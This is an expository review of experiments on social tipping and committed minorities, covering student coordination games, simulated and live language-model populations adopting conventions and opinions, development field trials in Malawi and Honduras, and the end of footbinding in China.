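In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied 1,020 students in 54 groups, without using confederates. Groups had 20 members in eight of the experiment's nine conditions. Players met random partners and chose "blue" or "green". At first everyone earned more from blue, and every group settled on it. Players' payoffs then changed one by one to favour green, at a rate that everyone knew, until the whole group would have been better off on green.

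When two partners chose different colours, both paid a penalty. Each person's penalty grew with the number of people in the group who chose the other colour, so the first people to leave blue paid the most.

Let b be the extra payoff from choosing the colour one prefers, p the largest possible penalty and f the share of the others on green. If the penalty is proportional to the share on the other colour, a player on green meets someone on blue with probability 1 − f and then pays p(1 − f). A player on blue meets someone on green with probability f and pays pf. For a player who prefers green, green is at least as good when

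b − p(1 − f)² ≥ −pf².

This simplifies to b ≥ p(1 − 2f), or

f ≥ 0.5 − 0.5·b/p.

The right-hand side is the group's tipping threshold. It is below one half whenever players prefer green, so green is risk-dominant. Everyone would also gain if the whole group switched to green.

Andreoni and colleagues assume that some people will switch before the group reaches this threshold because they think their example will speed up the change. If player i expects to bring the change forward by γᵢ rounds, that player's threshold falls to 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γᵢ)·b/p. Anyone whose threshold is below zero is willing to go first.

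Each condition had six groups:

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that moved to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 |
| Instant feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 |
| Information about what people in other groups had come to prefer | 43% | 4 |
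| Poll of preferences in period 14 | 43% | 5 |
| Reward for those who led the way to the winning colour | 43% | 3 |

The model correctly predicts the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions. Andreoni and colleagues used their data to estimate how γ varied between people, but the model also did well on groups they left out of the estimation.

Their estimates of γ (average 1.73, standard deviation 1.91) explain why the outcomes differ so sharply. At a tipping threshold of 30%, more than half of the players who prefer green have a threshold below zero and will go first. At 43%, only about 1% will, or one person across five groups of 20, and the average player's threshold is about 31%. The baseline groups therefore resemble Granovetter's crowds that never riot because too few people start.

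The formula for Granovetter's crowds with permanent seeds gives a critical mass of between 4% and 5% for the baseline condition, or about one committed player in a group of 20. This is far below the critical mass of a quarter in the naming experiment, partly because the players here already wanted to change. Andreoni and colleagues did not include a committed player, so their model implies this figure but their experiment did not test it.

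In a baseline group, people who tried green could go back to blue, and nearly all of those who led a change lost money by doing so. Even when the group moved to green, most of these leaders would have earned more if everyone had stayed on blue. They tended to tolerate risk and dislike conforming.

Groups could also make the trap worse. When players set the penalty themselves, they raised it over time, apparently to avoid the cost of a transition, though lowering it would have made the change easier. Players who had just lost a lot from a mismatch were especially likely to raise it.

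The tipping threshold was 43% in all five conditions in the lower half of the table, but the number of groups that changed ranged from one to five, so payoffs alone did not determine the outcome. A poll was the most effective, although it changed nobody's payoffs. It showed players that others also wanted green, which made each of them more confident that a switch would catch on. A higher γ in the model can account for this, but Andreoni and colleagues worked out how much higher only after seeing the results.

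Instant feedback reduced the number of people who tried to start a change, probably because they could see at once that nobody was following.

These groups had no seeds whose commitment could lapse. Players who moved to green did so for their own payoffs, and once most of the group had moved, green was a best response for everyone who preferred it. This design gives the clearest evidence of a lasting change, though only in a population whose preferences had already shifted.

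### A minority in the best-connected positions

In the experiments described so far, anyone could meet anyone. Kearns, Judd and colleagues, in *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, placed 36 students on networks with about 101 links, an average of five or six neighbours each. Each student picked red or blue, could change colour at any time, and saw only the neighbours' colours. The students earned money only if all 36 agreed within a minute. Some earned more if the group agreed on red and others if it agreed on blue. The difference was either weak ($1.25 against $0.75) or strong ($1.50 against $0.50).

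In 27 of the 81 runs, the experimenters gave one colour preference to the 6, 9 or 14 best-connected students and the opposite preference to everyone else. The group reached agreement in 24 of these runs, always on the minority's colour, even when the minority was only six students, a sixth of the group. Most students began with the majority's colour and later switched.

Members of the minority could switch colour whenever they liked and often did, so they were not permanent seeds. The student who earned the most over the whole session accepted the less profitable colour in 27 of the 55 runs that ended in agreement. But holding out carried little risk until the minute had nearly run out, because nobody earned anything before everyone agreed.

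Students who stuck to their preferred colour against most of their neighbours tended to earn more, especially if they did so in the first nine seconds. But only five runs failed because a student held out against all their neighbours for more than the last two seconds.

When one side had strong incentives and the other had weak ones, the side with strong incentives won 18 of the 22 runs that ended in agreement. The group agreed in 14 of 27 runs when both sides had strong incentives, and in 19 of 27 when both had weak ones.

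It is harder to say how much of the minority's success came from its position, because Kearns and colleagues always gave the minority the best-connected places and never tested an equally small minority in ordinary ones. The same 36 students also played all 81 runs, although the experimenters shuffled their positions each time and varied which colour each student saw, to prevent a habit of always choosing red. The game ended once everyone agreed, so it is unknown whether the minority's colour would have lasted.

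### Irrational players who delay everyone else

*Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (Fehr and Tyran, 2007) reports an experiment testing Haltiwanger and Waldman's theory that irrationality matters more when people's actions reinforce each other than when they offset each other. The irrationality came from the subjects themselves, none of whom was committed to a particular action.

Fehr and Tyran put 76 students in Zurich into groups of four for 30 periods. In each period, every student chose a price from 1 to 30 and stated what average price they expected from the other three. In ten groups, a student's best price rose when the others' average rose. In the other nine, it fell by the same amount. The incentives were otherwise the same, with the same single equilibrium and the same loss in payoff for deviating from the best price by a given amount.

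After 15 periods, when the groups were playing the equilibrium, the experimenters halved the amount of money in the game. They handed out new payoff tables, and everyone knew that everyone had them. The change lowered the average equilibrium price from 25 to 12.5 but left real equilibrium payoffs the same. Fully rational players would have cut their prices at once.

Two mistakes could affect the prices students chose. The tables gave payoffs in nominal points, which students had to divide by the others' average price to find their real earnings. Anyone who skipped this step would favour high prices. Students could also stay too close to the old price out of habit.

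| | Actions reinforce | Actions offset |
|---|---|---|
| Average price in the first period after the change, compared with equilibrium | 6.6 above | 1.2 below |
| Students playing the exact equilibrium price in the first two periods | 23% | 67% |
| Periods in which prices differed significantly from equilibrium | 8 | 0 |

Most students chose a price close to the best one given what they expected from the others, so the delay came from their expectations. Where actions reinforced each other, even a student who fully understood the change had reason to keep the price high, because others might not have understood it.

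Fehr and Tyran also found that the share of students with rational expectations differed between the two versions, which the theory leaves out. It was 49% when actions offset each other and only 26% when they reinforced each other. Fehr and Tyran suggest that mistakes are easier to notice, and cost more, when the best response to a mistaken crowd is to do the opposite. The strategic setting may therefore affect how many people behave irrationally, as well as how much influence they have.

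Prices in the reinforcing groups still reached the new equilibrium, about 12 periods after the change, because there was no other equilibrium for them to settle at. In a coordination game with two equilibria, a similar delay might leave a group at the old one permanently.

Part of the contrast may come from how the experimenters presented the payoffs. *The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment* (2018) argues that certain entries in the payoff tables attracted students' attention, and that these entries differed between the two versions. Changing them in new experiments reduced the difference in the first price response by 59%. The paper attributes the rest to students seeing fewer prices as worth considering when actions offset each other.

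## Experiments on populations of language models

Researchers have also run the naming game with language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Each agent is a separate copy of a model. The experimenter gives it a memory by listing its past games in the prompt, the text the model receives before answering. The experimenter can also make some agents give the same answer for thousands of rounds, which is hard to do with people.

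### Some words are harder to replace than others

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used four models (three versions of Meta's Llama, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Every agent in a population ran the same model. In each game, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent was prompted to maximise its own points and shown its last five games, but was not told that it belonged to a population.

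With 24 agents and ten letters, every model's populations settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds. They were more likely to settle on some letters than others. In a version with only Q and M, agents without memory chose each letter about half the time, yet all 40 populations of Llama 3.1 settled on M.

The bias comes from how the model responds to its history. When a Llama 3.1 agent has failed to match twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, it picks M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it picks Q only 45% of the time. Flint Ashery and colleagues call the letter that tends to win "strong" and the other "weak".

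They then started populations with one letter in every agent's memory and added committed agents who always played the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the population.

| Model | Agents | To replace the strong letter | To replace the weak letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
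| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

A match is worth the same on either option, as in Centola and colleagues' experiment, so q is one half and best-response players would be equally hard to move in either direction. For three of the four models, the bias acts like a difference in payoffs and makes them easier to move in one direction, as in the stag hunt.

The range from 2% to 67% may partly reflect differences between the experiments rather than between the models. The Llama 3 agents remembered only three games instead of five, and a shorter memory lowers the critical mass in the memory model described earlier. Llama 3 also had only three runs per experiment, against ten for the others. In a population of 24, each extra agent adds about four percentage points, so estimates at that size are coarse. Most of the runs were also limited to 30 rounds, and smaller minorities might have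 succeeded with more time.

Llama 3.1 populations that started with Q in every memory switched to M without any committed agents. So although ten committed agents could move a population from M to Q, it would presumably return to M once those agents were no longer committed.

### Replacing the model with a table of probabilities

Querying a model for every move is too slow for large populations, so Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used a lookup table in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. With two words and a memory of five games, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories, including the shorter ones from its first few games. The researchers gave the model each history once and recorded the probability it assigned to each word. A simulated agent looks up its current history in this table and draws a word with those probabilities. The results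 closely matched those from live models.

The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, with pairs of words such as "tall" and "short". In small populations, chance often decides which word wins. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, every population that reaches agreement settles on the strong word.

They also calculated whether a population that agrees on a word keeps using it after a small disturbance. For most combinations of model and word pair, either both words are stable or only the strong one is. If a committed minority gets the population to adopt the weak word and then leaves, the population would therefore keep using that word if both are stable, but drift away from it if only the strong one is.

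### Committed agents on networks

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used these tables in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* to place up to 100,000 agents on networks. Their experiments with committed agents used 10,000 agents. All the uncommitted agents started with a memory full of agreement on the old word.

They defined the critical mass as the smallest committed fraction that converts the population in at least half of the runs. To find it, they ran 200 simulations at a given fraction and counted the populations that switched within the time limit. If at least half did, they tried a smaller fraction, and if not, a larger one. Each step halved the range that could contain the critical mass, and they stopped when the range was at most one percentage point wide. They repeated this for each model and for eleven pairs of words, in both directions.

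In the most uneven network, a few agents had up to 100 neighbours and almost a third had only four. A second network was much more even. The table gives the median critical mass for three ways of placing the committed agents.

| Committed agents | Most uneven network | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents ("hubs") | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

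Committed agents placed at the hubs were needed in the smallest numbers in every condition. Kearns and colleagues' experiment with students left open how much the minority's success depended on its position, and this result helps answer that question.

The number of links seems to explain most of the difference. On these networks, the chance that an agent's next partner is committed roughly equals the committed agents' share of all link ends. With random placement, this is their share of the population, which is 16% at the median for the uneven network. Based on the distribution of links, the best-connected 2.6% of agents also have about 16% of link ends, and the least-connected 34.9% have about 17%. On the more even network, the same calculation gives about 13% for all three placements. So agents abandon the old word at about the same rate of contact with committed agents, wherever those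 agents are placed. These are medians over many models and words, so the agreement is approximate, but it suggests that hubs matter mainly because they take part in more conversations.

The results also varied widely around the medians. On the uneven network, the average critical mass for hubs was 9.0%, more than three times the median. Some conventions collapsed with between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000, too few for the method to measure reliably. In seven conditions, all with the committed agents in the least-connected places, the old word survived until the whole population was committed. In another 15, all with Llama, the old word collapsed without any committed agents.

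### Why networks are usually easier to tip

Passaro and colleagues also compared networks with a fully mixed population, placing the committed agents at random in both. These are the median critical masses:

| Model | Word to replace | Everyone has four neighbours | Most uneven network | Fully mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | strong | 12.2% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | weak | 5.1% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
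| Phi-4 | strong | 12.8% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | weak | 10.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | strong | 42.2% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B | weak | 7.0% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | strong | 30.7% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | weak | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Networks with few links were clearly easier to tip in five of the eight rows, probably for the same reason that small neighbourhoods were easier to convert in the best-response model. With 10% committed agents and four neighbours each, about 5% of agents have at least two committed neighbours, so they keep getting the new word from them in at least half of their games. In a fully mixed population, each agent gets it from committed agents in only about one game in ten.

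Fixed neighbours can also help the old word survive, because agents who agree with one another keep reinforcing it. This may be why the order reversed for the strong words in Llama.

Passaro and colleagues tested whether populations need fixed neighbours to reach an initial agreement. Large, fully mixed Llama populations never agreed on either "young" or "old". On the two more even networks, all of them agreed, but none did when the experimenters reshuffled the links before every game. They didn't repeat the critical-mass experiments with reshuffled links, so the explanation for those results remains untested.

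*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) studied rewarded naming games between live copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, on networks of 16 agents with three neighbours each and no committed agents. The agents' choices were close to best responses to their partners' recent choices, which is how agents behave in the memory model. Some networks, especially those with tightly linked local groups, settled with several letters in use. These groups resemble the cohesive groups that stop a best-response cascade, although here no one had chosen the new behaviour on purpose.

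### Withdrawing the committed agents

In an experiment on opinions, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*) removed the committed agents after the population had switched, which none of these naming-game experiments did. They showed each agent a list of all the others' opinions and asked which of two opinions it wanted to support. The agents got no reward for agreeing and had no memory of earlier answers.

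In one example, 50 ordinary agents mostly supported "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". The experimenters added 35 stubborn agents (41% of the enlarged population) who always supported the second option. The ordinary agents changed sides, and most of them kept their new position after the stubborn agents left. In another example, 225 stubborn agents (82% of the total) moved the ordinary agents from renewable towards non-renewable energy, but the ordinary agents returned to renewable energy once the stubborn agents had gone.

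De Marzo and colleagues explain the difference with a formula that fits nearly all the results from nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. If a share x of the population supports B, an agent picks B with probability

Φ(x) = ½·(1 + tanh[β(2x − 1 + h)]).

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is their bias towards B, which is negative if they prefer A. With a committed fraction p, the population settles where x = p + (1 − p)·Φ(x). This is the same equation as for Granovetter's crowd, with a different curve. For β = 3, it gives these results for a large population that starts on A:

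| Support for B at which an agent is equally likely to pick either | Critical mass for B | Does B last without the committed agents? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13% | yes |
| 50% | 24% | yes |
| 60% | 36% | yes |
| 75% | 54% | no |

At this value of β, B lasts after the committed agents leave only if that midpoint is below about 72%. If the midpoint is higher, the influence of a B majority is too weak to outweigh the agents' own preference, however long the committed agents stay. If it is lower, the committed agents can leave as soon as the rest of the population would move to B without them.

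Where both outcomes are stable, the one a population reaches depends on its history as well as its current members. De Marzo and colleagues slowly changed the number of stubborn agents in one direction and then the other. At the same number, the population could be in either outcome, depending on which one it had come from. The formula predicted the observed tipping points well. In some cases, fewer than one stubborn agent for every ten ordinary ones was enough to tip the population.

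### Stubborn agents who persuade almost nobody

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, found that stubborn agents had much less influence. The agents were eight small models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and each gave a percentage for its confidence that a claim was true. The claims included facts, common myths and questions with no settled answer. The prompt showed a model its own earlier estimate and then another participant's, and asked for an updated figure, with no reward for agreement.

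Dhayalkar measured how each model responded to 49 combinations of the two estimates, for 45 claims and four ways of wording the message. Dhayalkar then fitted a function to each model's responses and used it to simulate 10,000 agents over 30 rounds. Some agents always stated 95%.

Raising the share of stubborn agents from zero to 10% changed average confidence by at most 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the share of runs in which the population agreed fell sharply for most of the models Dhayalkar reports. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, it fell from 90.7% to 16.7%, and for Llama 3.1 8B from 100% to 0%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell only from 91.4% to 70.4%. Dhayalkar concludes that stubborn agents divide a population instead of persuading it.

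The fall in agreement is partly a result of how Dhayalkar defined agreement, which was a standard deviation below 0.12. If the stubborn agents are counted, the 10% of agents at 0.95 push the standard deviation above 0.12 whenever the other 90% agree perfectly on an estimate below 0.55. Consistent with this, agreement fell least in the two models whose populations ended up most confident.

The stubborn agents had only a small effect on the average because the models' estimates drift by themselves. If agents instead moved halfway towards whichever neighbour they heard, 10% of agents fixed at 0.95 would raise the others from 0.5 to about 0.85 in 30 rounds, but by only about 0.02 in the first round. On false claims, Llama 3.1 8B's estimates fell by about 0.09 per exchange on average, which is more than enough to cancel that rise. On true claims, they rose by about 0.19, so the stubborn agents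 could add little.

These results come from the fitted functions, not from live agents. Dhayalkar found that the functions predicted each step in live populations of 12 agents better than simple averaging did, but did not report a live test with stubborn agents.

### Why the results differ

The naming game rewards an agent for matching its partner, which gives it a reason to use its partner's word. An agent estimating whether a claim is true gains nothing by matching, and another participant's estimate is useful to it only as evidence. Easley and Kleinberg distinguish direct benefits from information in the same way. A committed agent that keeps saying "95%" is a poor source of evidence, but the models may not treat it as one, since they don't remember who said what.

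Reward can't be the whole explanation, because De Marzo and colleagues' agents had no reward and still followed the majority. But those agents had to choose between two options and saw everyone else's choice at once, whereas Dhayalkar's could change their estimates slightly and heard from one neighbour at a time. The topics also differed, and a model may have a firm view on whether goldfish have a three-second memory but none on whether to say Q or M. No study has varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so it is hard to say which matters most.

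The network made almost no difference to the final average in Dhayalkar's simulations, but it often changed the critical mass in those of Passaro and colleagues. This fits the same explanation, since which neighbours a model has matters little if its own drift determines where it ends up, but a lot if it is trying to match them.

### Agents who move away from a neighbour

The proof that fixed seeds make a cascade grow and stop assumes that B never becomes less attractive when another neighbour adopts it. Language models sometimes seem to violate this assumption. Dhayalkar found that when two participants' estimates differed by at least 0.30, between 5% and 24% of updates, depending on the model, moved away from the other participant's estimate.

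Not all of these updates break the rule. A model whose estimates always drift down, whatever it hears, will also move away from anyone with a higher estimate. It breaks the rule only if hearing a higher estimate makes it go lower than it otherwise would. Dhayalkar also asked the models to reconsider without hearing from anyone. Between 4% and 38% of all updates went outside the range of the two estimates in a direction that this drift couldn't explain. Some of these updates overshot the other estimate, which doesn't break the rule.

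In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they had pairs drawn from seven models classify texts, for example as sarcastic or literal. When the two models disagreed, one saw the other's answer and explanation and then answered again. It often switched, but in 7% to 15% of cases, depending on the task, it became more likely to give its original answer. For some pairs, this happened in more than 40% of cases. The model also saw its own first answer again, which alone might have made it more likely to repeat that answer.

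If these reactions are real, a committed agent can push some of its neighbours towards A. Adding a seed could then reduce the number of adopters, and a cascade might shrink, cycle or depend on the order in which agents update, as in the row of three agents who prefer to differ from their neighbours.

A committed minority can still tip a large mixed population of such agents, because the outcome there depends on the average response. In De Marzo and colleagues' data, the chance of picking B rose with the share of others on B for almost every model and pair of opinions. If 24% of agents who hear B moved away from it and the rest moved towards it by the same amount, the net effect would still be about half as strong as if all had moved towards it. Losing the guarantee matters more in a small network, where an agent that moves away from B may be the only link between two groups.

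Laustsen and colleagues also found that how far an agent moved depended more on the agent than on who was trying to persuade it. A model that gave the same answer every time when alone could be among the easiest to persuade. In a mixed population, the critical mass might therefore depend mostly on which models the committed agents meet. The naming-game experiments couldn't test this because each population ran on a single model.

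The models are also small or have since been overtaken by much stronger ones, and larger and newer models may be easier or harder to tip. De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models follow the majority more closely, which means a higher β in their formula. A higher β makes it harder for a small minority to overturn an established majority, but it also makes a new majority more likely to last once the minority has left.

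## Field experiments and historical cases

An experimenter can tell a confederate or a language model to play B permanently, but an organiser in a real village can only train people, visit them or pay them a little in the hope that they adopt. Many seeds in field experiments therefore don't adopt at all, let alone permanently.

### Two trained farmers in each village

For *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (2021), Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues worked with Malawi's Ministry of Agriculture in 200 villages. The new behaviour was pit planting, in which farmers sow maize in shallow pits that hold water, instead of on ridges. Only 9 of 4,004 farmers had used it the year before. Pit planting raised yields by about 44% among trained farmers who took it up.

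The ministry's field staff, known as extension agents, trained two farmers in each village and relied on them to teach the others. Beaman and colleagues mapped each village's network by asking households whom they consulted about farming. They then simulated a threshold model, in which a farmer becomes informed about pit planting once enough of their contacts are informed, to find the two seeds who would spread the information furthest in four years. Finding the best seeds is hard in general, but with only two to place, a computer can try every pair.

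They randomly assigned 50 villages to each of four ways of choosing the seeds:

- Threshold of two: the best pair if most farmers need two informed contacts. These were usually two well-connected farmers, with about 17 and 13 contacts, who had some contacts in common.
- Threshold of one: the best pair if one informed contact is usually enough. One seed was well connected, with about 17 contacts, and the other was nearer the edge of the network, with about 7.
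- Geography: the best pair for a threshold of two, if people's contacts are the people who live near them. These seeds had only about 9 and 6 contacts. They were also poorer, because people with many close neighbours tend to have little land.
- Agents' choice: whichever two farmers the extension agents would normally pick. These had about 13 and 10 contacts.

The choice of seeds matters much more when farmers need two informed contacts. In Beaman and colleagues' example of a network of eight farmers, 70% of the possible pairs of seeds inform everyone within two rounds if one contact is enough. If farmers need two, 40% of the pairs inform nobody else, and even the best pairs reach only three of the other six.

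The table shows the results, adjusted for small differences between the groups at the start. The figures for year 3 cover 141 villages in two of the three districts.

| Seeds | Villages with an adopter besides the seeds, year 2 | Year 3 | Other farmers using pits, year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of two | 67% | 85% | 7.4% | 11.1% |
| Threshold of one | 58% | 73% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
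| Geography | 53% | 73% | 7.6% | 8.8% |
| Agents' choice | 42% | 54% | 3.8% | 7.5% |

After three years, the survey found no adopters other than the seeds in nearly half the villages where agents chose the seeds. It covered only about 24 randomly chosen households per village, plus a few others, so it could have missed some adopters. But if every farmer in these villages had had the same 7.5% chance of adopting, only about 15% of samples of 24 would have contained no adopter. Pit planting therefore spread in some villages and stalled in others, as a threshold model predicts, although differences in soil and slope between villages could have the same effect.

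The simulations help narrow down the threshold. If one contact were enough, 85% of the villages where agents chose the seeds should have had an adopter in the sample by year 2, twice the real figure. With a threshold of two, 70% of the villages with seeds chosen for that threshold should have had one, close to the real 67%. But the same simulation put the other three groups below 50%, and two of them did better than that, so farmers may well differ in how many contacts they need.

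The evidence that the choice of seeds matters is stronger than the evidence for a threshold of two. On the first measure, villages with seeds chosen for a threshold of two did better than villages where agents chose the seeds, by more than chance would explain. Their lead over villages with seeds chosen for a threshold of one could be due to chance. By year 3, all the differences in the share of farmers using pits could also be due to chance.

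### Seeds who did not adopt

The extension agents trained 93% of the chosen seeds or their spouses, and each seed who used pits in the first year received a gift worth $8. Only 30% of the seeds used pits that year, compared with 5% of similar farmers whom the agents hadn't trained. The seeds' adoption rate stayed about the same for two more years, although the gift wasn't offered again.

If the two seeds in a village decided independently, neither adopted in about half the villages, and both did in only 9%, so a cascade in which farmers wait for two neighbours to use pits could hardly have started. In the model, however, the threshold is a number of informed contacts, and a trained farmer can inform others without digging a pit.

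Beaman and colleagues derive this threshold from a farmer's decision about whether to ask about a new method. Asking takes time and may make the farmer look ignorant. Each informed contact provides one noisy piece of evidence about whether the method pays. A farmer with only one such contact may not ask, because that evidence would be too weak to change their mind.

This makes the Malawi experiment a test of learning rather than coordination, like the spread of hybrid corn in Iowa. A farmer whose yields have risen therefore has no reason to stop using the new method if the seed farmers stop.

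Data on individual farmers also suggest, though not conclusively, that the threshold is above one. Beaman and colleagues compared farmers who knew two trained seeds with farmers in similar network positions whose contacts had no training. In year 1, knowing two seeds raised the chance of having heard of pit planting by 8 percentage points, from a base of 22%, while knowing one made no difference. In year 2, knowing two seeds raised the chance of using pits by 3.9 points, from a base of 4.4%. Knowing one raised it by 1.2 points, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. By year 3, neither effect on adoption was distinguishable from zero, perhaps because the information had reached people through other routes by then.

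### Varying the number of seeds in Honduras

In *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, Airoldi and Christakis (2024) varied both how many households were seeds and which ones. Their experiment covered 24,702 people in 176 villages in the western highlands of Honduras. Health workers visited the seed households every month for 22 months to teach them about pregnancy, newborn care and childhood illness. Depending on the village, they visited 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 75 or 100% of households.

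In half the villages, the researchers picked these households at random. In the other half, they picked a random household, then a random friend of that household, and sent the health workers to the friend. On average, a person's friends have more friends than the person does, because someone with many friends appears on many people's lists of friends. This method, called "friendship nomination", finds well-connected people without a map of the network.

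About two years after the first survey, and shortly after the visits ended, Airoldi and Christakis measured 117 outcomes among all participating residents, including those who had not received visits. Of the outcomes, 68 concerned knowledge, 44 practices and 5 attitudes.

They then asked what share of households the health workers needed to visit before a village's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of villages where they visited everyone. For the belief that a woman should be at least 18 when she has her first child, visiting 32% of households was enough. In the villages with friendship nomination, 98.4% of respondents held this belief, compared with 98.7% where health workers visited every household.

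This share is the point beyond which further visits add too little to detect, not a critical mass. It is easy to reach if the visits do little. For 84 of the 117 outcomes, Airoldi and Christakis found no clear effect on the visited households themselves. For those outcomes, a village with few visits will look much like one with full coverage, because neither has changed much. The finding that partial coverage nearly matched full coverage for 113 of the 117 outcomes is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

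For 34 outcomes, friendship nomination reduced the share of households needed by an average of 7.4 percentage points. Many households missed visits, so Airoldi and Christakis also ran the comparison counting a household as treated only if it received at least 15 of the 22 visits. Nomination then did better for 93 outcomes, but by an average of only 2.9 points. The benefit was largest in villages where few households had visits.

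Airoldi and Christakis conclude that knowledge spreads more easily than practices. Their comparison of targeting methods supports this only weakly, since the saving from nomination was 7.7 points for knowledge and 7.0 for practices, with widely overlapping margins of error. The clearer difference is that practices responded more strongly as the share of visited households rose, which would make sense if people need several examples before they change what they do. Some effects reached friends of friends of the visited households.

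The seeds here were even less like permanent adopters than the farmers in Malawi were, because they were households that had been offered advice and could ignore any of it. The experiment also ended too soon to show whether the changes would last after the visits stopped.

### Copying or learning

Airoldi and Christakis use "contagion" to mean any effect of the visits on households that didn't receive them. A mother might start treating diarrhoea with zinc because a neighbour explained why it works, because she saw several neighbours doing it, or because she would feel out of place if she didn't. She is playing a coordination game with her neighbours only in the last case, and only then would she have a reason to stop using zinc if they did.

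Withdrawing the seeds would help separate these motives, but neither experiment did so. If people had been coordinating, adoption should fall where the seeds' neighbours had not yet reached their thresholds, and hold elsewhere. If they had been learning, it should hold everywhere as long as the practice seemed worthwhile.

Estimating thresholds is also difficult because people with two adopting friends usually differ in other ways from people with one. To address this, Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025), in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, used a nationwide marketing campaign to randomly expose people to either one or two friends whom the marketers had encouraged to share a coupon for mobile data. Randomisation makes the two groups comparable, so it can isolate the effect of the second friend. It can't show whether people learned something from that friend or wanted to match them, and an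 encouraged friend, like a trained farmer, may not be a user.

The best placement of seeds also depends on how many adopting contacts people need before they adopt. Hsiao and Christakis (2026) report, from three studies, that targeting people with many ties may fail when those people are clustered together. Clustering seeds wastes effort if one contact is enough, but it can help where people need two, as in Watts and Dodds' simulations and probably in Malawi.

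### Families who pledged together

The pledge associations that campaigned against footbinding in China were much closer to committed minorities. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, Mackie (1996) argues that they ended a custom that had lasted about a thousand years.

Families began to bind a girl's feet when she was about six to eight, bending the four smaller toes under the sole and wrapping the foot tightly to keep it small. Footbinding was extremely painful and left women partly crippled. By 1835 it affected between 50% and 80% of Chinese women, depending on the region. Parents said they did it so their daughters could marry well, and even families who disliked the custom followed it for that reason. Imperial edicts against it in 1665 and 1847 had no effect.

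In 1874, missionaries founded a society for their converts. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. A promise about daughters alone might have left those daughters without husbands, but with both promises, the members' children could marry one another. The members could therefore be both committed and rational because, like a self-supporting seed group, they gave each other a reason to stick to the new behaviour.

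Mackie describes the end of footbinding with two numbers. The first, k, is the smallest group that would be better off giving up the practice together, even if nobody else did. The second, t, is the tipping point, beyond which natural feet are the better choice for every family.

Suppose that foot-binding is worth 2f to a family and natural feet are worth 6f − 2, where f is the share of other families who have given up binding. Mackie argues that bound feet were a mark of rank and worth more when they were rarer, so the value of binding rises with f. When everyone binds, each family gets 0.

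1. Natural feet are worth 0 when f is 1/3, so k is a third of the families. A larger group gains by switching together.
2. The two choices are worth the same when f is 1/2, so t is half the families. A group of just over a third does not tip the rest.
3. The group then campaigns. Suppose it persuades everyone that binding is worth ½ less than they had thought, and natural feet ½ more. The tipping point falls to 1/4.
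4. The group is now larger than the tipping point, so everyone else gives up binding too.

In this example, the temptation to break the pledge lasts until the tipping point, although Mackie writes that it disappears once the group reaches k. When a third of the families have natural feet, a member who keeps the pledge gets 0, while one who secretly goes back to binding gets 2/3. Until the tipping point, the group therefore relies on the damage that breaking a public promise would do to a family's honour. Mackie would be right if bound feet had no value as a mark of rank and families only wanted to match each other, because any group large enough to gain by switching would then already be past the tipping point.

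The pledge also had to last for years, because parents decided about binding when a girl was about six but found out only when she was grown whether anyone would marry her. But the custom could not easily return, since each year more girls grew up with natural feet.

### Did the pledges end footbinding?

The timing supports Mackie's account. A national Natural Foot Society began in Shanghai in 1895, and a Chinese-led society followed in 1897, eventually reaching 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures must refer to girls of binding age, since older women would still have had bound feet. We would expect this slow start and sudden collapse near a tipping point.

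General modernisation explains the timing less well. Parents still arranged more than half of urban marriages between 1900 and 1938, so footbinding ended well before the main changes in Chinese marriage. In 1865 a missionary thought the custom was spreading as families could better afford it.

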